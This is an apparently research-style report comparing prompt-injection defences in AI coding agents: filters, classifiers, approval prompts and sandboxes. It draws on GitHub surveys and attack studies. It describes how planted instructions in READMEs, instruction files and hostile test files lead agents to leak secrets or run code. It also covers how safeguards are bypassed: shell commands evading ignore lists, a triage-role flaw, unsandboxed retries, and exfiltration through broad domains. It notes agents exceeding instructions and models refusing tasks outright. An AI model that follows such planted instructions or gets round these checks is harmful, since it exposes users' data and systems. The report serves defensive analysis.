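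The Action also sets a time limit on comments, dropping any posted after the event that started the run, so that a stranger cannot wait for a maintainer's approval and then add new text. In *Claude Code Action Bug*, Sood reports a flaw in version 1.0.185 of the Action, in which the permission check and the time limit referred to different events. Somebody with a triage role, who may manage issues but not change code, could use the mismatch to put text into a run, regardless of how well the Action recognised suspicious text. The vendor rated the flaw high severity.

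Anthropic documents stripping for content in general but does not specify whether the same filter applies when the agent reads an issue by running a command. For projects that open the Action to everyone, Anthropic recommends restricting Claude's tools, and its example allows a command that prints an issue.

Anthropic advises projects to keep their own version of the repository in the main working folder when the Action starts, and to put the files from an outsider's pull request in a subfolder. This protects the project's configuration, but the agent may still read the files in the subfolder, and Anthropic does not document stripping them.

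The Claude Code base action, a more basic program, is the clearest case of "documented as absent". Anthropic states that the base action does not check the permissions of whoever triggered the run or restore project configuration from the project's own branch, and refers users who need these protections to the full Action.

### Codex and Mistral Vibe

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026) describes a sandbox and an approval policy as Codex's protection, and mentions no filter on file content or command output. Codex also has an automatic reviewer, but it checks only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. For example, it doesn't check a README before the agent reads it, but it would check a later request for network access. Parts of Codex are open source, so someone could in principle check the code to see how it handles input.

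OpenAI restricts what Codex gets from the web. By default, Codex's search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection, but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. An attacker must first get a page into the index to reach Codex through it, and cannot tailor the page to a particular visitor when it is read. OpenAI does not say that it removes instructions from indexed pages. If the user gives Codex full access, search switches to live results by default. Commands that Codex runs have no network access unless the user turns it on, so by default they cannot bring in text from the web.

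Mistral's Vibe Code Web runs coding sessions in a remote sandbox. Mistral's *Security* (May 2026) lists READMEs, documentation, workflow files and sample data as possible carriers of prompt injection, along with command output, web pages and comments. Most vendors are less specific about repository files. Mistral says that content from outside the prompt "is treated as data for reasoning", but it describes no mechanism for enforcing this. The mitigations it lists apply after the agent has read the text. Users can watch the agent's commands and file changes, and GitHub's rules for protected branches and required reviews still apply to what the agent uploads.

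### The products compared

The dates in the first column refer to the documentation. "Not checked" means that the comparison did not include the product's documentation or code, so the entry is not evidence for or against filtering.

| Product | Repository files | Issues and comments | Web pages | Command output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent (April and July 2026) | Not documented | Documented: strips hidden text; excludes comments by people without write access | Not documented | Not documented | GitHub; GitHub |
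| Copilot CLI (July 2026) | No stripping or screening documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | GitHub |
| Claude Code, auto mode (November 2026) | Documented: screens files the agent opens and adds a warning; strips comments from an automatically loaded CLAUDE.md | Documented: screens them if they arrive through a tool | Documented: replaces most pages with another model's answer; screens fetches | Documented: screens it and adds a warning | Anthropic; Anthropic |
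| Claude Code, manual mode (November 2026) | Not documented, apart from comments in CLAUDE.md | Not documented | Documented: replaces most pages with another model's answer | Not documented | Anthropic |
| Claude Code Action (June 2026) | Not documented | Documented: strips five kinds of hidden markup; optional filter by author | Not documented | Not documented | *Security* |
| Claude Code base action (June 2026) | Documented as absent: restoring the project's own configuration | Documented as absent: checking who triggered the run | Not documented | Not documented | *Security* |
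| Codex (June 2026) | Not documented | Not documented | Documented: searches OpenAI's index by default; no cleaning described | Not documented | OpenAI |
| Mistral Vibe Code Web (May 2026) | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Mistral |
| Cursor | Documented: excludes files on an ignore list; other operations not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Documented as absent: terminal commands can get round the ignore list | Cursor |
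| Gemini CLI, Antigravity, Devin, Windsurf, Kiro, Amazon Q | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |
| OpenHands, Goose, Cline, Aider, opencode, Qwen Code | Not checked, including for injection detectors in their code | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | None |

Claude Code's auto mode has the widest documented coverage, but it relies mostly on screening, which leaves the suspect text in place. The filters that delete text cover less. Copilot cloud agent and the Claude Code Action apply theirs to text that GitHub stores separately from the project's files. This text is easier to filter than files because the platform or the Action collects it before the agent starts and can clean it at a single point, and the cleaned version doesn't have to be saved back to the repository. A file can reach the model through a reading tool, a search or a shell command, and the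 agent may have to edit it afterwards.

### Ignore files

Shell commands can bypass the ignore lists of Cursor and Docker because the agent's harness runs each command as a separate program, which opens files with the user's own permissions and does not check the lists.

Claude Code's rules against particular commands have a related weakness. According to Anthropic, they apply to a command as written, and it recommends its sandbox for network limits that don't depend on the wording. An operating system can apply a limit to every program the agent starts, so a file it blocks stays blocked even in the shell. A sandbox may not hide files by default, however. The default settings that OpenAI describes for Codex restrict where the agent can write and whether it can use the network, but let it read the project's files without asking.

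The surest way to exclude a file is to remove it from the machine the agent works on. The contractor could remove the client's documentation folder, including the invisible characters in it, from the working copy before starting a session. The vendored library has to stay because the tests need it.

### What would reach the agent from the client's archive

Vendors have put their strongest documented filters where researchers have found the most attacks. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub outside READMEs, 39 were in the opening text of issues. The READMEs of two million repositories contained only four attacks, which were two texts that each appeared in two copies of a project. HTML comments held the hidden text in 105 of the 107 repositories whose READMEs addressed AI agents, so a filter that removed only HTML comments would have caught almost all of it.

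However, the survey covered only hidden text and left out source code, commit messages and instruction files. It therefore cannot show whether attacks in those places, or attacks in visible text, are rare. Those places matter most to the contractor, whose archive has no issues or comments.

GitHub does not document stripping HTML comments from repository content, so Copilot cloud agent might see the one in the README if the contractor uploaded the project to GitHub and gave the agent the job. OpenAI also documents nothing that would keep the comment from Codex. In Claude Code's auto mode, the probe would scan the README, the documentation page and the library's source as the agent opened them, and might add a warning to any of the three.

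Anthropic describes auto mode's probe as scanning tool outputs, and an instruction file that the harness loads at the start of a session is not a tool output. If the client's hostile line were in a CLAUDE.md, it would reach the model as part of a user message, without a documented scan, even in auto mode. The probe would scan the line if the agent later opened the file with its reading tool, but the line would already have been in the model's context since the session began.

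## How well filters and resistant models perform

Filtering a file prevents harm only if the file contains an attack that the model would otherwise have carried out. By late 2026, researchers had measured how often people plant such attacks and how often models carry them out, but mostly in separate studies with different agents and definitions of success. Published attack success rates range from zero to more than 80 percent. Much of that spread comes from test design, so a rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could change and which safeguards were on.

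### How often people plant instructions

The best evidence on real attacks is the GitHub survey by Nakibly and Babo. They collected every public issue and pull request opened from June to September 2026, about 95 million items, and added about 47.6 million items, including comments, from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. A program found hidden text in 4.9 million of these 142.7 million items. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141 candidates, of which 7,890 contained only text from the projects' own templates. Reviewers read the remaining 5,251 and confirmed that 2,281 had hidden text aimed at AI agents, about 16 per million items collected.

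Only 43 of these were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Another 1,519 were messages from projects to their own agents, 374 steered what an agent writes, and 345 restricted agents or tried to expose them.

The average is a poor measure of the risk to any one project. Nineteen of the 43 attacks appeared in repositories of six large vendors, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine used the names of the target agent's tools or output fields, which the attackers must have learned from the project's workflow files. The most common aim, in 19 attacks, was to steal secrets. But one account filed the same bait text in eleven of its own repositories, so there were fewer attackers than attacks.

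Hidden text aimed at agents rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests between June and September. Most of that growth came from projects coordinating their own agents. The monthly number of attacks was 15, 5, 8 and 4, with no clear trend.

Nakibly and Babo found only four attacks in the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories. They also checked 250,000 repositories from one week in October 2026, in case attackers preferred obscure new projects. They found no attacks in that sample.

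All these counts are lower bounds. The survey excludes visible instructions, and its classifiers may have missed some hidden ones. Its coverage of comments is thin because, by August 2026, GH Archive held only about 2 percent of the issue volume in the researchers' own collection. None of these samples include projects that clients send privately as archive files.

### Telling attacks from ordinary text

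A filter has to find a few attacks among millions of harmless texts. Matching known attack phrases works badly on GitHub. In Nakibly and Babo's one-month trial, 116 of 123 matches were false alarms.

Nakibly and Babo's language models were also poor at identifying attacks. The second model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 reviewed items as attacks, but reviewers confirmed only 32. It put the other 11 real attacks in a milder category. This is largely because attacks are rare. A screen that raised a false alarm on one harmless text in 10,000 would produce about 14,000 false alarms over the whole survey, compared with 43 real attacks. Nakibly and Babo could tolerate false alarms because people checked every candidate, but a coding agent usually has to act on a screen's result immediately.

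Kao and colleagues tested detectors on ReadSecBench, their collection of 500 real READMEs, each in a harmless version and a version with a planted request for private files. They asked six language models, in one short question, whether the file was safe, and also ran LLM Guard, a package of ready-made scanners. The table shows, for some of these detectors, the share of files each one flagged.

| Detector | Harmless README | Instruction in the README | Instruction in a linked document |
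|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| OpenAI o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM Guard, prompt injection scanner | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| LLM Guard, code scanner | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The two scanners are useless here because they flag harmless files as often as hostile ones. An installation guide normally contains commands and web addresses, so a rule that treats these as suspicious will flag nearly every guide.

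Kao and colleagues conclude that neither rules nor models detect these attacks reliably without too many false alarms. The best models did better than that conclusion suggests, flagging 80 to 90 percent of instructions in the README itself and no harmless files. They did much worse when the instruction was in a linked document, probably because the README then contained little more than a link. A harness that screens each document as the agent opens it, as Claude Code does in auto mode, has another chance to catch the instruction there. The models tested are also old now, and a more careful prompt might have improved their results.

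### What stripping hidden text achieves

Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks from their survey against five models to test whether the attacks would work. Each model played the kind of agent that the attack targeted, such as one that labels new issues, and could request shell commands, file reads, labels and comments. The tools were mock versions that did not execute these requests. Every model received each attack once as raw text and once with HTML comments removed, which made 430 runs.

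Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra carried out none of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model in the test, carried out 8 of 43 (19 percent), one of them only partially. Seven of those eight targeted agents that sort issues. Projects tend to choose small, fast models for this job because the agent runs on every new issue.

Luna also did the survey's first round of screening, and it flagged all 43 of these texts as possible injections. It later followed the instructions in eight of them when its job was to process the issue. This suggests that a separate screening step can catch instructions that the same model would follow while working, although any attacks that Luna missed in screening never reached the replay.

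No model complied with an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This result was almost guaranteed, because all 43 attacks were in HTML comments. It confirms that the remaining visible text was harmless and that deleting comments is enough to stop this kind of attack. The test did not cover attacks in visible text or in other hiding places that a filter might miss.

Stripping comments also helped models that resisted the attacks. On the raw text, Opus returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, and Sonnet in 16. These refusals stopped the attack but left the user's task undone. With the comments removed, empty answers fell to 6 for Opus and 4 for Sonnet.

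The replay was also limited to one response from each model per run, so it could show only the first step of an attack that needed several. The researchers wrote typical instructions for each agent, but real projects use their own prompts and harnesses, which may be stronger or weaker.

The same filter would have deleted 2,238 other hidden texts from the survey, about 52 for every attack. Projects rely on some of these texts, such as the claims that stop two agents from starting on the same issue.

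Some legitimate markers are risky because they record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check, and anyone who can comment can type the same marker. Nakibly and Babo found 47 of these in 10 projects. They did not check whether the programs that read these markers verify the author, and they saw no attack that copied one.

### When the attack is in an instruction file

The replay delivered every attack as the text of an issue or pull request. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) compared this route with instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, testing eleven attack scenarios on agents that review contributions and handle issues automatically. Each run created a temporary repository, submitted the hostile content, let a real GitHub workflow process it and checked the outcome. A language model judged whether a review had missed a planted flaw, and the researchers checked each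 verdict.

Simulations missed most of the attacks that worked in real workflows. The researchers also ran 69 possible attack routes, 14 of which worked on GitHub, through three simulators. AgentDojo detected four of those 14, and the other two detected none. The simulators lacked details of the hosted machine, such as where it stores an access token. They were not designed for this setting, but their results show that a low attack success rate in a simulation may not hold in a real product.

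The table gives the number of attacks that worked against each model.

| Model | From issue or pull request text | From an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
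| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Seven of the nine models followed both instruction-file attacks, including four that had resisted every attack in the issue or pull request text. An instruction to reveal a secret key failed in all five runs against each Gemini model when it was in the pull request's description, but worked in all five when it was in GEMINI.md. Another attack used an instruction file to direct the reviewer to leave certain security code to a different team. With that file present, Claude did not report a flaw that it had reported without it.

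Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, so models can become more resistant to this kind of attack too. But the researchers tested only these two and did not optimise new ones against the models that resisted.

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences on nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks. Deleting every Markdown file from the working copy left three attacks working and made one ordinary task fail. Ignoring contributors outside a trusted list stopped all nine attacks but also made one task fail. This filter stopped every attack because they all came from outsiders, and it would not affect a hostile instruction file that the project had already accepted. Restricting the agent's tools left five attacks working, and keeping an access token off the machine's disk left six. Combining these two measures with deleting Markdown files left two.

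If the contractor deleted every Markdown file from the client's archive, this would remove the README's visible sentence, its HTML comment and the hostile line in AGENTS.md, but it would also remove the installation notes and the build instructions.

Earlier agents followed instruction files even more readily. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put 314 planted instructions into rule files for Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with automatic approval of commands turned on. In Cursor's automatic mode, 66.9 to 84.1 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the project. Copilot's rates, measured on one project, were 41.1 percent with one model and 52.2 percent with another. The 84 percent maximum, which people still quote, describes products and models from mid-2025.

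### How the user's request changes the risk

An agent asked to follow documentation may also treat malicious directions in it as part of its job. Kao and colleagues asked an agent to install software by following its README, which contained planted requests to send out a private file. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had access to files, a terminal and the network. The requests succeeded in up to 85 percent of runs, counting only those in which the file reached an outside server. Results were similar across programming languages and positions in the README. Direct commands worked better than suggestions. The agent was much more cautious about emailing a file than about copying it to a server, although this comparison used only seven runs for each combination.

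*Beyond the Payload* (August 2026) varied the user's tasks, the style of the requests, and the agent's skills or rules. Its main experiment ran Codex with GPT-5.4 in 20 real repositories, with four tasks, four request styles, three sets of skills or rules, and two versions of each attack, for 1,920 runs. The agent could run anything without approval. An attack counted as successful if a planted secret reached a test server.

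This was mostly a test of hostile code. The researchers put the code in a build or test file, where it ran if the agent built the project or ran the affected tests, so the model did not have to mistake data for an instruction. The success rate depended strongly on the task:

| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
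| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

Reading the hostile file first did not reliably protect the agent. In a comparison of several agents, when agents had read the file, they warned the user in 35.7 percent of installation runs but only 11.3 percent of test runs. *Beyond the Payload* suggests that agents inspect a build file as something that might need fixing but treat test files as tools to use. The contractor's request to fix failing tests is phrased as a repair, but the agent will probably start by running the whole suite, so the risk may be closer to that of the test runs.

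The wording of the request mattered less, though very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29 percent. In one repository, the agent made 37 tool calls and ran two test commands when given the short request, compared with 52 and six for the standard request. If this is typical, short requests are safer only because the agent does less. Hurried requests full of typos seemed to make warnings slightly rarer, but the difference could be due to chance.

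Explicit security rules led to more warnings without clearly reducing successful attacks. The warning often came after the hostile code had already run.

Liu and colleagues found that neither the task nor the wording had much effect. In a smaller check, 15 to 19 of 20 planted instructions succeeded, whatever the user asked for. The results probably differ because of where the attack was placed. Cursor used the rule file for every task, while hostile code in a test file does nothing until something runs it.

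### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack set contains attacks that researchers prepared in advance and use unchanged on every system, which makes products easy to compare. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the system responds and revises the attack. A real attacker can do the same by installing the agent and practising on it.

Liu and colleagues planted the same 20 commands in rule files, with small changes to the surrounding text. Depending on that text, between 0 and 19 of the commands succeeded. A researcher who had tried only the least effective version would have concluded that the agent was safe.

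Vendors publish some results of adaptive tests in system cards, the reports they release with new models. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, also without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. After 200 attempts, 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded, or 57.1 percent with safeguards on. The coding result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model resists attacks in other environments.

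Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, compared with 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Fable 5 could reflect the model's own resistance, safeguards around it, or both. If it is a share of all attempts, it also doesn't show how many scenarios had at least one successful attack.

The Decoder, citing the system card for Claude Opus 5, reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but that result held only with auto mode on. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts. Neither figure is specific to coding.

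OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figure for coding. For Google's models, the coding figures come from Isbarov and colleagues rather than a Google system card. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed the malicious instructions in both of their instruction-file attacks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most direct comparison between vendors. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten runs of each. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that could cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or committing fraud.

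No attack succeeded in 720 runs against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, with the input probe and the action classifier both on. Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 had the same result. Without those safeguards, the average attack success rate for Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the rate was 5.83 percent with automatic review and 19.03 percent with full access.

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so the test could show little about what auto mode adds. The test also used a shared set of browser tools and included tasks that relied on screenshots, so it was not specifically a test of repository files. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of its automatic reviewer shortly before publication, which could change the Codex results.

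Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to any of the models in the published results. The zero therefore shows that attacks developed for an older Claude model did not carry over to the newer ones, but not how the newer models would perform against attacks optimised directly against them.

### What zero successes allow

Even in a perfect test, zero successes would leave some room for a real risk. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence, set the chance equal to 0.05:

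(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 720 independent trials, the upper limit is about 0.4 percent, or one success in 240 attempts. For the 43 attacks in Nakibly and Babo's replay, it is about 7 percent for each model that complied with none, and even that limit counts eleven copies of one bait text as separate attacks. The approximation is too rough for only five trials, where the exact formula gives 45 percent. Isbarov and colleagues get 43.4 percent with a slightly different method.

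However, the 720 runs against Opus 5 were not independent. Ten runs of one scenario share the same planted text, task and tools. If the model recognises the attack in the first run, it will probably recognise it in the other nine. Repeating a scenario measures how much the model's behaviour varies from run to run, but adds little information about attacks that were not tested.

In the extreme case, all ten runs of a scenario always have the same outcome. There are then only 72 independent results, and the upper limit rises to about 4 percent. Between the extremes, statisticians estimate an effective number of trials:

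effective trials = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of runs of the same scenario, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.5, the test would be equivalent to about 131 independent trials, and the limit would be about 2.3 percent. Anthropic's result alone is not enough to estimate ρ, because every run had the same outcome.

Other tests suggest that repeated attempts can have very similar outcomes. In Isbarov and colleagues' experiments on GitHub, the five runs of each attack always had the same outcome, so they gave little more information than a single run. The results for Opus 4.6 show a similar pattern. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would have broken about 98 percent of scenarios. Even 200 attempts broke only 78.6 percent, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break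 than others.

Even the 4 percent limit applies only to attacks that resemble the 72 in the test. The calculation treats those scenarios as a random sample from a larger population, but an attacker chooses the attack most likely to work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Two results for Opus 5 in auto mode

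Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks that got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute hostile code in three or four of five runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. This result and the zero in 720 can both be correct.

The two tests measured different things. Trajectory Labs measured how often the model acted on planted instructions. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepts a reader's objection that Rehberger's attack is not classic prompt injection, because the model never follows malicious instructions from outside. The agent misjudges what an ordinary action will do because of its surroundings. A model that resists every planted instruction could still make this mistake, as the results for hostile test files also suggest.

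Rehberger was also attacking this particular product, while Trajectory Labs used attacks developed against an older model. The commissioned test estimates an average success rate over a set of scenarios, which can be near zero even if a single attack outside that set usually works. Rehberger's five runs measure how reliable a finished attack is, but not how long it took to find or how many other ideas failed first.

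Rehberger describes the samples as small. The method that Isbarov and colleagues use gives a true success rate of about 23 to 88 percent for three successes in five, and about 38 to 96 percent for four in five. Even 23 percent is too high to dismiss as a rare accident.

Before Rehberger published the attack, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. He gave the example of a project whose documentation tells the agent to fetch a helper program before running the tests. Many legitimate projects require this step, so the request and the command may look normal even if the program is hostile.

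## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Suppose the contractor's agent has read the hostile line in AGENTS.md and started to follow it. It might send a private file to an outside server, delete something elsewhere on the contractor's computer, or add a backdoor to the client's source code. Approval prompts, automatic reviewers and sandboxes can often prevent the upload and the deletion. They are much less effective against the backdoor, because the agent needs permission to edit source code to do its job.

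### Approval prompts

An approval prompt lets the user stop an action before it happens. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode allows only reading without a prompt, so the contractor would see one for most edits and commands. Codex shows far fewer prompts because, by default, it can read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder without approval. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to run commands that use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

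When an agent asks to run a shell command, the user sees the command and can approve it once, approve it and skip similar prompts in future, or refuse. But the command may reveal little about what it will do. If a hostile test would upload a private file, the user sees only a request to run the tests, which they already wanted to do.

When Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026, it reported that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. The figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most of those commands were probably harmless. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes that users reject, but they may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job rather than because it seems unsafe.

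A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that it was a coding study. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent), including 800 that testers had approved. If the testers had checked every command alongside auto mode, they would have stopped only 6 more, and 110 would have got past both.

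Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the contractor would. The commands were also obviously dangerous, while those in a good injection look routine.

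Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Other users write rules that approve whole families of commands in advance. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can run any program. One person had pre-approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

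Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the study because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have been riskier to begin with.

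### Claude Code's action classifier

In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews the riskier actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, it checks shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the project folder. File reads and edits inside the folder skip it. When auto mode starts, the harness sets aside any rules it detects that allow arbitrary code to run, such as the one for `python`, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

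The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness withholds tool outputs. It also withholds the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action. Suppose a file instructs the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation". The classifier never sees that file, but it sees the agent uploading passwords without a request from the user, which is enough reason to block the upload. However, the classifier cannot check where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether that name came from a search result or the agent made it up.

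Each action first goes through a fast filter that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags the action, the model considers it again with written reasoning. Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

| Set of actions | Size | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
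| Real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17 percent figure represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

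Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier now also receives facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught.

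When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness returns to manual approval, or stops the session if no user is present.

For the contractor, the classifier would probably block an upload of private files, which Anthropic now puts in a category the classifier is designed never to approve. It would be less likely to stop a hostile test. It can evaluate a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the script's text appears in a tool call, but it does not receive the test files that came with the archive. It receives a request to fix failing tests and then a command that runs them. By default, it also treats the current repository, here the client's project, as trusted.

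### Codex auto-review

Codex users can send approval requests to a reviewing agent instead of answering them personally. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this agent reviews only actions that would otherwise need approval, such as a network request or an edit outside the permitted folders. It does not review actions that the sandbox already allows.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how often actions are reviewed and denied with 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

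Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer sees relevant tool outputs, and it can look up missing facts itself, such as where a job name came from. But it may also read the text that misled the main agent, and could be misled too. Trębacz and colleagues found cases of this in their own attack tests.

In synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. It denied 99.3 percent of prompt injections that aimed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2 percent when deletions and data tampering were included, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. They don't give the number of cases, so the uncertainty in these rates is unknown.

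In the Trajectory Labs test described earlier, fewer attacks succeeded against Codex with automatic review than with full access. Full access also turns off the sandbox, so automatic review may account for only part of the difference.

### The Codex sandbox

A sandbox enforces fixed limits without having to judge what an action means, as a reviewer must. On the contractor's machine, the operating system enforces the limits on Codex. By default, Codex can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and its commands have no network access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that programs started by those commands inherit the same limits.

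This protects the contractor even if neither the model nor the user notices anything wrong. If a hostile test tries to upload a private file, the test runs but cannot connect to the outside server. The attacks in *Beyond the Payload* needed this kind of connection, which Codex's default settings are meant to block.

The project's `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders stay read-only. The first holds the project's history and Git's settings, and the other two can hold instructions and settings for the agent. Without this protection, an agent could change a setting that gives it more freedom in the next session.

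Codex also recommends read-only access for any folder without version control, which may include the client's unpacked archive. In that mode, the contractor has to approve every edit and command. If the contractor first puts the project under version control, Codex recommends the ordinary mode. The contractor can then compare the agent's changes with the original files and undo them.

Many projects need network access to download libraries. If the user turns it on, commands can connect anywhere unless a separate setting limits them to listed domains. The list is empty until the user adds domains to it. The setting also blocks connections to the user's own machine and local network by default, so a hostile program can't easily reach a private database or an office printer. OpenAI warns that an attacker who controls a domain's address records may be able to get round that block.

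Codex can also run in a container on OpenAI's servers, where it can't reach the contractor's computer. A setup phase, which has network access and any secrets the user has provided, installs libraries. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, so an injection the agent reads later can't make it reveal them. The agent also works offline by default. However, a hostile installation script could have both the secrets and a network connection during setup.

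### Claude Code's sandbox and Copilot's limits

Claude Code and Copilot cloud agent limit the agent in different places:

| | Codex on the user's machine | Claude Code's sandbox | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No | Yes |
| Network access | None | No domains until the user or the classifier approves them | GitHub, package registries and some other listed hosts |
| What the network limit covers | Commands and the programs they start | Shell commands and the programs they start | Programs started through the agent's shell tool |
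| Where changes can go | Project and temporary folders | The same folders, for shell commands | One branch of the repository |

The contractor has to turn on Claude Code's sandbox, which doesn't work on Windows without a Linux layer. Anthropic says that if a required component is missing, commands run without the sandbox unless the user has set the program to stop instead. The agent's file tools, hooks and external tool servers run outside the sandbox. To put them under the same limits, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

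When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may request to rerun it outside. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed", and in auto mode the classifier decides. If the user has already allowed that kind of command, it runs outside with no prompt. A stricter setting turns these retries off. With retries allowed, a harmful command can run outside the sandbox if the user approves it carelessly, the classifier misjudges it, or it matches an old rule that the user may have forgotten.

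The list of approved domains can also be too broad. The sandbox normally checks a connection's hostname without reading the encrypted data. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let stolen data out, because many people can store files there.

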